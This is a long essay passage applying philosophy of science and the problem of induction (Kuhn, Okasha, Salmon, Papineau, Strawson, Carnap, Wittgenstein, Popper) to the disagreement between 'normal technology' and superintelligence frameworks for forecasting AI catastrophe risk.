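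One could also ask why theories with Kuhn's five values should be true. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn gives the values no grounding, so they provide only a minimal kind of objectivity. Norton, in notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, also considers Kuhn's paper deeply flawed. Sankey wants methodological rules that reliably lead to the truth. But scientists would have to judge the rules' reliability from past cases in which simple, accurate theories turned out to be true, and they would use accuracy and simplicity to decide which theories were true, so the support would be rule-circular.

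### Are these frameworks paradigms?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two views as worldviews, each a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods and predictions. They report problems that resemble incommensurability. When Kokotajlo's group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. The group then asked about 2035 or 2045 and saw Narayanan and Kapoor's lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only within the superintelligence worldview.

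The phrase "human ability" caused a similar problem. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, Alexander argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. They thought he had missed the point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability. Both sides can understand the result of a contest once someone specifies whether AI is competing against an unaided person or a trained team with software.

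That suggests the frameworks are hard to translate into each other, which is a milder problem than having no common measure. The frameworks also lack what Kuhn considered most important in a paradigm, a solved problem that a whole community copies. Economists have studied how electricity spread through factories, and METR has measured AI's growing abilities, but nobody has yet used either framework to correctly predict a transition to strong AGI. The claims within each framework may not be so tightly linked, either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can coherently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety.

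*Why They Disagree*, a study from December 2025 revised in September 2026, tests more broadly how much common ground exists. It used language models to extract the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. For existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs, each with an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one by different speakers. In 82% of the pairs, the two arguments reached incompatible conclusions. The study then used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved their other disagreements.

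| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun cites the history of countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy says this history does not apply to disasters that leave no second chance.

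The small share of disagreements about definitions is evidence against a deep failure of communication, but the evidence is limited because the speakers were guests on one podcast and most never debated each other. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. The study also doesn't show whether the speakers weigh Kuhn's values differently, because "What is desirable" refers to outcomes such as extinction or mass unemployment, not to qualities of theories. A disagreement about whether accuracy matters more than scope would probably appear in the table as one about causes or forecasts.

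### Confident estimates before a paradigm

Many people who work on alignment call their field "pre-paradigmatic". For Kuhn, this is the period before a science has its first paradigm, when competing schools use different methods and spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. AI safety fits this description fairly well. Some people infer that nobody in such a field should be confident about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

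A field can lack a paradigm and still support confident predictions, provided they don't depend on its disputed theories. Before anyone had the germ theory of disease, people knew that plague was deadly because they had counted the dead. There is no comparable record of outcomes from building superintelligent AI, so a confident estimate of that risk depends on theories that other informed people reject.

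Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if the normal-technology framework is right and 40% if the superintelligence framework is right. Someone who gives each framework a 50% chance, and ignores all others, should estimate the risk at 20.5%. Her estimate would exceed 35% only if she were at least 87% confident in the superintelligence framework, and would fall below 5% only if she gave it no more than about a 10% chance. So an estimate near either end of the range requires her to be fairly sure that one framework is wrong.

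Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who look for a middle ground between the frameworks may end up with an inconsistent "hodgepodge". That is a reasonable worry about combining half of one causal story with half of another, but it doesn't apply to this average, because each story stays intact and she is only unsure which is true. However, the lack of a paradigm doesn't justify a 50% weight on each framework, so she still needs a prior over them.

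Researchers in a field might agree sooner if they first accepted common standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight such standards, including releasing data and code, reporting failures, matching the strength of claims to the evidence, and having an independent team try to break any major safety result. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for such practices. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim.

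The pilot probably makes independent checking look rarer than it is, because a paper can't usually cite its own replications, which other researchers do later. Navaie also coded the papers alone. A fuller study of at least thirty papers is in progress. But the high score for admitting limitations suggests that alignment researchers share at least one norm.

Both frameworks could accept most of Navaie's rules, and the joint statement also calls for transparency and independent audits. But some of the reasoning behind the rules is less neutral. Navaie presumes that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure is unacceptable until researchers have analysed it exhaustively, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms, to trying to prevent every harm. The rules cover claims about research results, so researchers could obey all eight and still disagree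 about whether electricity is a good precedent for AI.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on strategy instead. They argue that people need institutions that preserve human agency alongside AI, and enough international stability to build those institutions. As with the joint statement's policies, someone could support both goals without deciding which framework is correct.

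### Three values, three frameworks and a cycle

Even if everyone adopted Kuhn's values, they would need a way to combine them. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn versus Arrow* (2011), Samir Okasha argued that there may be no acceptable way to do this. He treated the values as voters and the theories as candidates, then applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about elections.

Suppose we compare the two frameworks with a third, in which AI surpasses humans at everything, but only after many decades. The scores in this table are invented.

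| | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Slow superintelligence | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Fast superintelligence | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |

We can set the totals aside for now and use only the order within each column, preferring whichever framework wins on most values. Normal technology then beats slow superintelligence on accuracy and scope, slow superintelligence beats fast superintelligence on accuracy and simplicity, and fast superintelligence beats normal technology on scope and simplicity. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever framework we choose, we prefer another to it.

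Majority rule is not the only method that fails. Arrow's theorem, applied to theories, says that with three or more theories no way of combining the rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It gives an overall ranking without cycles for every possible combination of rankings by the values.
- If every value ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the values rank those two.
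- No single value always decides the result.

Kuhn said that scientists can reasonably combine the values in many ways, but if Okasha is right that Arrow's conditions apply, no way of combining them is reasonable.

Okasha prefers to solve this problem by measuring how much better one theory is than another, instead of only ranking them. If we can do that, normal technology wins in the table with 18 points, because its large lead in accuracy outweighs its small losses on other criteria. But adding the scores assumes that a point of simplicity counts as much as a point of accuracy. If it counts five times as much, slow superintelligence wins with 38 points to 34 for each of the others.

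Statisticians sometimes have a principled way to weigh a model's simplicity against its fit to the data. The Akaike information criterion, a common method for choosing between models, accepts an extra parameter only if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by more than 1. This rule comes from a proof about how well models will predict new data, which assumes that the same process generates the new data and the old. That assumption is reasonable for many experiments, but people dispute whether it holds for AI before and after strong AGI.

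Michael Morreau replied to Okasha in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* (2015) that Arrow's first condition is too demanding for science. Voters can rank candidates in any order, but a straight line is simpler than a complicated curve whatever the data are. If theories can be ranked in only one way on some values, such as simplicity, many of the combinations of rankings Arrow considered can't occur, and his theorem no longer rules out an acceptable method.

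Suppose the scope and simplicity rankings in the table are fixed and only the accuracy ranking can change as evidence arrives. Ignoring ties, there are six possible accuracy rankings of the three frameworks, and majority rule produces a cycle for only one of them, which is the one in the table. Another method avoids the cycle by always putting normal technology last and ranking the other two by accuracy. It satisfies Arrow's other three conditions for these rankings, but it is a bad method because no evidence could ever move normal technology out of last place. Morreau therefore rebuts Okasha's proof that no good method exists, but we still have to find one.

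### Salmon's Bayesian reading of Kuhn

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science, or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Wesley Salmon had already proposed comparing two theories with the odds form of Bayes's theorem. Accuracy enters through the likelihoods, because an accurate theory makes the observed evidence probable. Other values, such as consistency with accepted theories and some kinds of simplicity, can enter through the priors, which express how plausible the theories are before the evidence is considered.

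Comparing two frameworks is easier than calculating the probability of one by itself, which would require knowing how probable the evidence is if some framework nobody has thought of is true. That quantity cancels when we divide one framework's posterior by the other's.

The theorem also specifies how prior plausibility trades off against fit with the evidence. If one theory starts out ten times as plausible as its rival but gives the evidence a tenth of the probability, the two end up equally plausible. This is an instance of Okasha's escape, since it uses amounts and not just rankings. The theorem also preserves much of what Kuhn said about disagreement, because two scientists can both follow it and still choose different theories if they began with different views of what is plausible.

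Scope is harder to include because a framework with more scope makes more claims, and adding a claim can never make a theory more probable. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework may be somewhat more probable because it doesn't describe the distant future. But that omission makes it less helpful to someone who needs to plan for that future, so the more useful framework might not be the more probable one.

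For AI, the result of Salmon's method depends mostly on the priors. The joint statement implies that the likelihood ratio for most events of the next few years is close to 1. Suppose METR's evidence of faster research favoured the superintelligence framework by 3 to 1, which is probably generous. Someone who started at 10% would move to 25%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 75%. They would disagree about which framework is more likely to be right only because they had judged the frameworks' simplicity or consistency differently before looking at the evidence.

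Salmon wanted priors to reflect scientists' experience of which kinds of hypothesis have succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor could use this to defend a high prior for the "normal technology" framework, because people have often predicted that a new technology would transform everything within a few years and have usually been wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could reply that predictions of slow progress in AI have often been wrong too. The two sides would be choosing different reference classes for their theories.

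Even if they agreed on a class, they would be assuming that the kinds of theory that have succeeded so far will keep succeeding. Hume's question about bread then applies to theories too. Kuhn's scientists seldom have to answer it, because they learn what is plausible from the community that trains them. People who study the future of AI have at least two communities to learn from, and each teaches its members to start from a different history.

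## Defending induction from inside a framework

People who learned what is plausible from one of these communities usually defend those judgments by the community's own standards. Everyone who reasons inductively is in a similar position, because nobody can examine induction without already having some way of reasoning. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this. If they are right, Hume asked for a kind of support that no way of thinking could have, and perhaps AI pessimists and optimists can also legitimately defend their frameworks from the inside.

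### Yudkowsky's reflective loop

Yudkowsky took this position in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), long before his book about superintelligence. He asks why he believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. If he cites the laws of gravitation, he has to explain why they will still hold tomorrow. If he cites Occam's razor, he has to explain why simple theories should go on working. Eventually his answers start to repeat, and he thinks this is unavoidable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

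1. He expects the future to resemble the past on the simplest and most stable level he can identify, because that rule has usually worked.
2. If the universe is simple, he can see why the rule has worked.
3. Natural selection could have given him a brain that uses such a rule, since it would have eliminated brains completely unsuited to reasoning.
4. He used the rule to reach these conclusions, but he has nothing better to examine it with.

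If he used a computer program to determine his beliefs, he would still be relying on his own judgement that the program is trustworthy. He also doubts that anyone could justify induction to a listener who started with no way of reasoning, because no argument could persuade such a listener.

This support for induction is rule-circular, but Yudkowsky distinguishes it from plain circularity. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences: "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Anyone who believes the first sentence has to believe the second. But nothing connects the ink with helium atoms, so the figure could be right only by a miraculous coincidence. Brains are connected with the world, because animals that badly misjudged it tended to die. Yudkowsky therefore asks whether the process that produced a belief could plausibly have led to the truth.

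He also holds that every assumption is open to question. He would start to doubt induction if the most stable regularities broke down, though he expects that in most such cases he would be dead, because his brain depends on chemistry continuing to work.

The test is good, but it works only for people who already accept a great deal. Yudkowsky learned about evolution and helium through induction, so a sceptic about induction will doubt his account of brains too. He admits that someone could call a scrap of paper with "Trust me" written on it a reflective loop, and he has no rule to exclude this. The appeal to natural selection is also limited. As he points out, selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, so it gives people some reason to trust their expectations about food and weather, but much less reason to trust their expectations about machines more intelligent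 than they are.

### A rule supported by its own failures

Yudkowsky imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that never works, they answer that it has never worked before. Philosophers call such reasoners counter-inductivists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them the same defence as the gambler who always bet against the usual result. Other odd rules can also support themselves. *Hume's Problem of Induction* cites Wesley Salmon, who asked why psychics couldn't gaze into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable.

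A run of successes gives an inductivist reason to keep trusting induction, and a long run of failures would give her reason to stop. A counter-inductivist would have to stop trusting her rule if it succeeded for long, which makes it a strange policy for someone who wants to predict correctly. But this does not refute her, because her rule has failed so far, and by that rule past failure is a reason to keep trusting it.

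Her expectations can even be coherent. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws three red and six white balls from an urn. Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 4/11 probability of being red. If that person knows the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and has put none back, the probability is 7/11. Bayes's theorem is compatible with both answers.

Suppose that nine AI systems in a row have been harmless. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 10/11 chance of being harmless. Someone who is certain that the systems are drawn at random, without replacement, from a pool that began with ten harmless and ten lethal systems gives it a 1/11 chance, because one harmless system and ten lethal ones are left.

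Only her certainty keeps her from learning that she is wrong. Her theory gave nine harmless systems in a row a probability of about 1 in 16,800, whereas Laplace's prior gave them 1 in 10. If she had started with just 1% confidence in Laplace's prior and 99% in her own theory, she would now have 94% confidence in Laplace's prior. So Yudkowsky's advice to keep every assumption open to question is valuable, since even a small doubt can be enough to overcome a bad prior.

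But the doubt helps only if the bad prior has made predictions that failed. The hypothesis that the first nine systems are harmless and all later ones are lethal gave the record so far a probability of 1, so conditionalising on the record multiplies its odds relative to Laplace's prior by ten. Most people would consider the hypothesis so improbable at the start that it would remain improbable after this update, but they would be relying on their prior, as they do when they reject "grue".

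### If induction is in fact reliable

The philosophers James van Cleve and David Papineau have argued that induction can support itself even though nobody can refute the counter-inductivist. They are externalists, who hold that facts a person is unaware of can make her belief justified. For example, she can know there is a table in front of her because her eyes and brain generally produce true beliefs, even if she doesn't know how they work.

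In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, meaning one that generally produces true beliefs. Suppose induction is such a process, and someone infers that it is reliable because past inductions have mostly succeeded. Her conclusion is true and she reached it by a reliable process, so on this definition she knows it. She did not need to know this beforehand, because it was not one of her premises.

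Papineau points out that even deduction depends on rule-circular support. Logicians can prove that their rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but they use deduction in the proof. Lewis Carroll made a related point in a dialogue from 1895. A tortoise accepts "p" and "if p, then q", but refuses to conclude "q". Achilles adds another premise, that if both of these are true then q is true. The tortoise accepts this premise and every similar one Achilles adds, but still won't draw the conclusion. If deduction is legitimate even though nobody can justify it to the tortoise, it seems unfair to reject induction because nobody can justify it to the counter-inductivist.

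Papineau therefore accepts that his argument will not convert her. He offers it only to people who already reason inductively and have no reason to distrust induction, and he says it is "not supposed to do very much".

He also concedes that the simplest form of induction, from "all observed As are B" to "all As are B", is unreliable. It misled Russell's chicken, and Goodman showed that it supports countless false predictions. Papineau would defend a more careful practice, in which scientists start with a limited range of possibilities and make observations that eliminate all but one. A few measurements can establish that copper melts at 1084°C because the range of melting points it could have is limited. This practice is much more reliable, but only when the true answer is among the possibilities. Like Norton's bismuth example, it depends on background facts, and people disagree about what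 the possibilities are for advanced AI.

Externalism can also make knowledge too easy to get. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, describes someone who expects an instrument to be reliable because it has been reliable so far, but who believes it has been reliable only because she trusts its readings, which she has never checked. If the instrument is in fact reliable, a simple externalist has to agree that she knows it is, although her argument is plainly worthless. Lipton calls this self-certification.

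He requires evidence to track the conclusion, which means roughly that if the conclusion had been false, she would not have drawn it. To put this in terms of likelihoods, suppose a forecasting method is either right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and it answers ten yes-or-no questions. If she looks up the answers and finds that all ten forecasts were right, the likelihood ratio is about 357 in favour of the method being right 90% of the time. If she assumes they were right because she trusts the method, she would have believed this however accurate the method was, and the ratio is 1.

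Lipton thinks induction's record can pass this test. People have checked many past predictions independently, and if induction were generally unreliable, they would have noticed the failures. He admits this has no force against a sceptic, but concludes that inferring induction's future success from its record is no worse than any other inductive inference.

### Not knowing which rule is reliable

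Externalists show that someone may know induction is reliable *if* it is reliable. A counter-inductivist can make the same conditional claim about her own rule. At most one of the two rules is reliable, but neither side can find out which by using its own rule, since each rule supports the conclusion that it is reliable.

Suppose an official must choose between two advisers who use different methods, and each vouches for her method by using it. Learning that whichever adviser has the reliable method also has knowledge does not help the official choose. *The Reliabilist Justification of Induction* raises this problem by asking whether someone can base decisions on her knowledge that induction is reliable without first knowing that she has that knowledge.

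The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* considers two explanations of what is wrong with such arguments. One is that they cannot rationally convince someone who doubts the conclusion, because she will doubt the premises too. The other is that they cannot restore trust in a source of belief once there is a reason to think it unreliable. Neither explanation covers someone who has no doubts because she has never considered whether her source is reliable. Such an argument would still let her know too easily that it is reliable. The article concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution. Cíntora Gómez's *¿Es legítima la justificación* goes further and denies that Papineau's kind of argument is a genuine justification.

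An externalist can reply that nobody could have what the critics want, because people have to start with some methods. Refusing to trust any method until they had proved its worth would leave them in what Papineau calls "philosophical catatonia". They can also make their methods more reliable, for instance by adjusting their instruments, without first answering the sceptic. This reply seems right about induction in general, because nobody has given us a serious reason to distrust it.

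Papineau offered his argument only to people who have no reason to doubt their own methods. Forecasters of the risk from AI can have such a reason, as the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did, because other careful people disagreed with them so much.

### Strawson on being reasonable

Other philosophers have responded to Hume's problem by arguing that the request for a justification is confused. In 1952, P. F. Strawson argued that we can ask whether a particular inductive inference is reasonable, just as we can ask whether a particular act is legal, because we have inductive standards and laws to judge them by. But it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to judge it by. He thought it equally senseless to ask whether inductive standards as a whole are reasonable, since following them is part of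 what "reasonable" means. Someone who still wants a justification may be making what he called "a demand that induction shall be shown to be really a kind of deduction".

Strawson's standards are useful in particular cases. He says that the evidence for a generalisation is strong when there are many favourable instances from a great variety of circumstances. The optimist has many instances of harmless AI systems, but none from circumstances in which the system could have overpowered everyone. By Strawson's standards, then, her evidence isn't varied enough to strongly support a conclusion about such systems. The pessimist also lacks evidence from those circumstances, because she hasn't seen such a system do any harm.

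The usual objection is that Strawson has changed the question. Laurence BonJour points out that we want to know whether there is reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true. A legal system can be unjust even though it makes no sense to call it illegal. Similarly, people could follow all the standards for calling a belief reasonable and still be wrong about most things. Papineau raises a similar problem and says this is why he relies on induction's actual reliability rather than on how people use words.

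Strawson can answer that he never claimed otherwise, because he treated whether induction will continue to succeed as a factual question, separate from whether it is rational. This keeps his view consistent, but people who ask about AI risk mostly want an answer to the factual question.

### Carnap on choosing a framework

Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions inside a framework from questions about the framework. A mathematician can use the rules of arithmetic to prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred. If a philosopher asks whether numbers *really* exist, Carnap thought no fact could settle the matter. In his view, the philosopher can only be asking whether to adopt the language of numbers, a practical decision that depends on how convenient and fruitful the language is.

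Carnap took a similar view of inductive methods in the early 1950s, when he compared choosing one to choosing a tool. His family of rules for predicting draws from an urn contains a number, k, that controls how quickly a person learns from what she draws. On this view, someone who adopts a small k is not claiming that the world is regular, so nobody can fault her for failing to prove that it is.

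But people usually choose tools because they expect them to work. Suppose someone has drawn a hundred white balls in a row and is choosing between k = 1 (Laplace's rule) and k = 10. Before the first draw, k = 1 gave that run a probability of 1 in 101 and k = 10 gave it about 1 in 1.15 billion, so the record favours k = 1 by more than 11 million to one. But if that is why she uses k = 1 for the next draw, she is assuming that the method that has predicted best so far will keep predicting well. This is an inductive assumption about methods, similar to the one Hume found behind predictions about bread.

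In the 1960s, Carnap relied more on intuition. He thought that people can recognise good inductive inferences much as they recognise valid deductive ones, and that nobody could teach either kind of logic to someone without this ability. This is probably his best defence, and it resembles the externalists' comparison with deduction. It works less well for choosing between values of k, where people's intuitions are vague, or between frameworks for thinking about AI, where people's intuitions conflict. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017), Franz Huber criticises Carnap's later response and prefers Reichenbach's vindication.

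### Wittgenstein's certainties

If someone says that information about the past cannot convince her about the future, Wittgenstein asks what information would: "If these are not grounds, then what are grounds?" He doubts that anyone could explain what more she wants.

In *On Certainty*, notes from the end of his life, Wittgenstein compared some beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. A historian investigating the age of a castle takes it for granted that the earth already existed a hundred years ago. She has not checked this, and it is hard to see how she could, because she would have to rely on documents and rocks whose age she could no longer take for granted. On this view, such certainties are neither justified nor unjustified. They belong to the background against which people justify other things.

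Wittgenstein did not think people choose these certainties, so he does not face Carnap's difficulty of explaining why we should choose one framework over another. A person who claims to doubt that bread will nourish her still eats it. Wittgenstein also allowed that certainties can change, as a river slowly shifts its bed.

One of his own examples shows how they can change. Around 1950, he treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and noted that the physics of the time ruled out getting there. He was right that nobody had been, but astronauts landed less than twenty years later. It was reasonable to take his certainty for granted in most inquiries, but it would have been a mistake for someone investigating what rockets would soon be able to do. "Machines do not overthrow people" may be a similar certainty. Most people can take it for granted in everyday life, but someone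 trying to find out whether advanced AI will be dangerous cannot, because it is part of her question.

### Doing without induction

Critical rationalists, who follow Popper, agree with Hume that no inductive inference is justified, but they hold that nobody needs induction. In their view, people guess at theories, criticise them and keep those that survive.

Infinitely many theories have survived every observation so far, including one on which aeroplanes stop flying next year. Popper preferred the theory that had best withstood severe tests, but Salmon objected that this gives no reason to rely on it for predictions. *Salmon on rational prediction* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2020) quotes his complaint that he was "given the run-around" when he asked how science can do without induction and was told to compare how well theories had stood up to past tests.

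Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) replies that people can fly in aeroplanes without inductive justification. Engineers keep their theories of aerodynamics because those theories withstand criticism, solve problems and explain things that other theories don't. They test models in wind tunnels, and planes carry a recorder so that engineers can find out what caused a failure. All of this is conjecture and criticism. The article adds that Salmon demands a justification without proposing any way to get one.

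That last remark is fair, since Salmon had no proof that induction works. Critical rationalists can also sensibly reject the theory that planes will stop flying next year, since it doesn't explain why they would. But a passenger who boards a plane stakes her life on its next flight. If she does so because the theory of how planes fly has survived tests, she is reasoning inductively. Otherwise, she has a well-criticised theory but no reason to think boarding is safer than jumping off a cliff in a home-made glider.

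A strict critical rationalist can accept this. She acts on the best available theory because there is no known criticism of it, without claiming that it is likely to succeed. This position is consistent, but an official who approved a powerful AI system on these grounds would have to tell the public that its good test results gave no reason to expect it to be safe.

### Why this framework?

These replies to Hume all say that justification comes to an end somewhere, whether in a reliable process, a shared standard, a practical choice or a certainty nobody doubts. Hume's question then returns as a question about the framework itself. If someone asks why she should reason within this framework and not another, there seem to be three possible answers:

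- The framework has a good record. This is a reason to rely on it in future only if frameworks that have succeeded tend to go on succeeding.
- It is useful. If this means that it has been useful, the same assumption is needed. If it means that it will be useful, that is a prediction.
- There is no reason. In that case the counter-inductivist has no reason for her framework either, and nothing makes her worse off.

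If these are the only answers, tying justification to a framework moves Hume's problem without solving it. Instead of asking why the next loaf of bread will nourish us, we have to ask why our standards for judging loaves will keep working. Usefulness can include qualities such as what Kuhn called fruitfulness, but a theory that has led to many discoveries might lead to no more.

Yudkowsky would accept the first answer and admit that it is circular, because he thinks the only alternative is to reason with less than his full ability. Externalists would add that the circularity is harmless if the framework is reliable. Schurz claims to avoid the circularity by trying to prove that following the method with the best record is a good policy whether or not that record continues.

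Carnap can reply that adopting a framework is an action, and that people can act without predicting success. Someone locked in a room may try the only key she has without believing that it will fit. But if she had several keys and time to try only one, she would want a reason to choose one key over the others.

Strawson and Wittgenstein would accept that no reason supports the framework as a whole, but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Reasons are things people give one another within a shared practice. The counter-inductivist has not offered a rival practice that anybody could live by, since it is hard to imagine how she would get through a day expecting water to burn her and floors to give way.

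That last reply is quite persuasive about induction in general. The counter-inductivist exists only in philosophers' examples, so it matters little that we can't refute her. But the reply works only if there are no serious rivals, and the debate over AI has some.

### A historian and a theorist

Suppose a historian judges new technologies by how earlier ones turned out, and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%. A theorist judges AI systems by what capable agents with different goals would have reason to do, and puts the same risk at 80%. Both are intelligent and consistent, and both use induction in everyday life, expecting bread to nourish them because it has before.

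Each can also defend her framework from the inside. The historian notes that people who trusted history over alarming theories have usually been right. The theorist notes that reasoning about incentives has often exposed dangers hidden by a good track record, as with Ponzi schemes. Each can explain the other's error. The historian thinks the theorist has fallen for an exciting story, and the theorist thinks the historian is making the mistake of Russell's chicken, which expected the farmer to keep feeding it because he always had, until he killed it.

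Each framework supports itself, but that does not help the historian or the theorist. If the historian's framework were wrong about superintelligent AI, it would still have had the same successes with railways and vaccines, so by Lipton's test those successes do not indicate whether it is right about AI. The same is true of the theorist's successes with fraud. An externalist would say that one of them may still know roughly how great the risk is, because her method happens to be reliable here. But neither could show this to the other, or to the official who has to decide whom to believe.

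Strawson's appeal to shared standards does not settle the dispute between the historian and the theorist, because both generalise from many cases and neither has a case of the right kind. Neither can claim Wittgenstein's kind of certainty for an assumption that the other seriously doubts. The official could follow Carnap and choose whichever framework would be more useful for policy. She might reasonably plan for the theorist's scenario because mistakes in that direction would be easier to correct, though the historian may dispute even that. But this choice would not make the theorist's 80% more likely to be accurate.

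Yudkowsky's essay suggests a more productive approach. He observes that people who leave a religion notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered, without first discarding all their beliefs to judge the religion from outside. The historian and the theorist can likewise look for failures that their own standards require them to take seriously.

The historian might consider chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers introduced around 1930 as safe refrigerants. They had been in use for more than forty years without apparent harm when two chemists argued from theory in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The theorist might consider Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted from population growth and food supplies that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines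 on that scale did not happen.

If these cases persuade each of them to give the other's framework a 10% chance of being right for AI, the historian's estimate rises from 0.5% to about 8.5%, and the theorist's falls from 80% to about 72%. The same doubt makes the historian's estimate 17 times as high but lowers the theorist's by only a tenth, because an average depends much more on a large number than on a small one. So to keep her estimate roughly the same, someone with a very low estimate needs to be far more certain of her framework than someone with a high one.

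The historian and the theorist still have to decide whether 10% is the right amount of doubt. Chlorofluorocarbons and famines are only two cases, and they may disagree about which others to count. But they can discuss that without first refuting the counter-inductivist, because both agree that a method's failures count against it.
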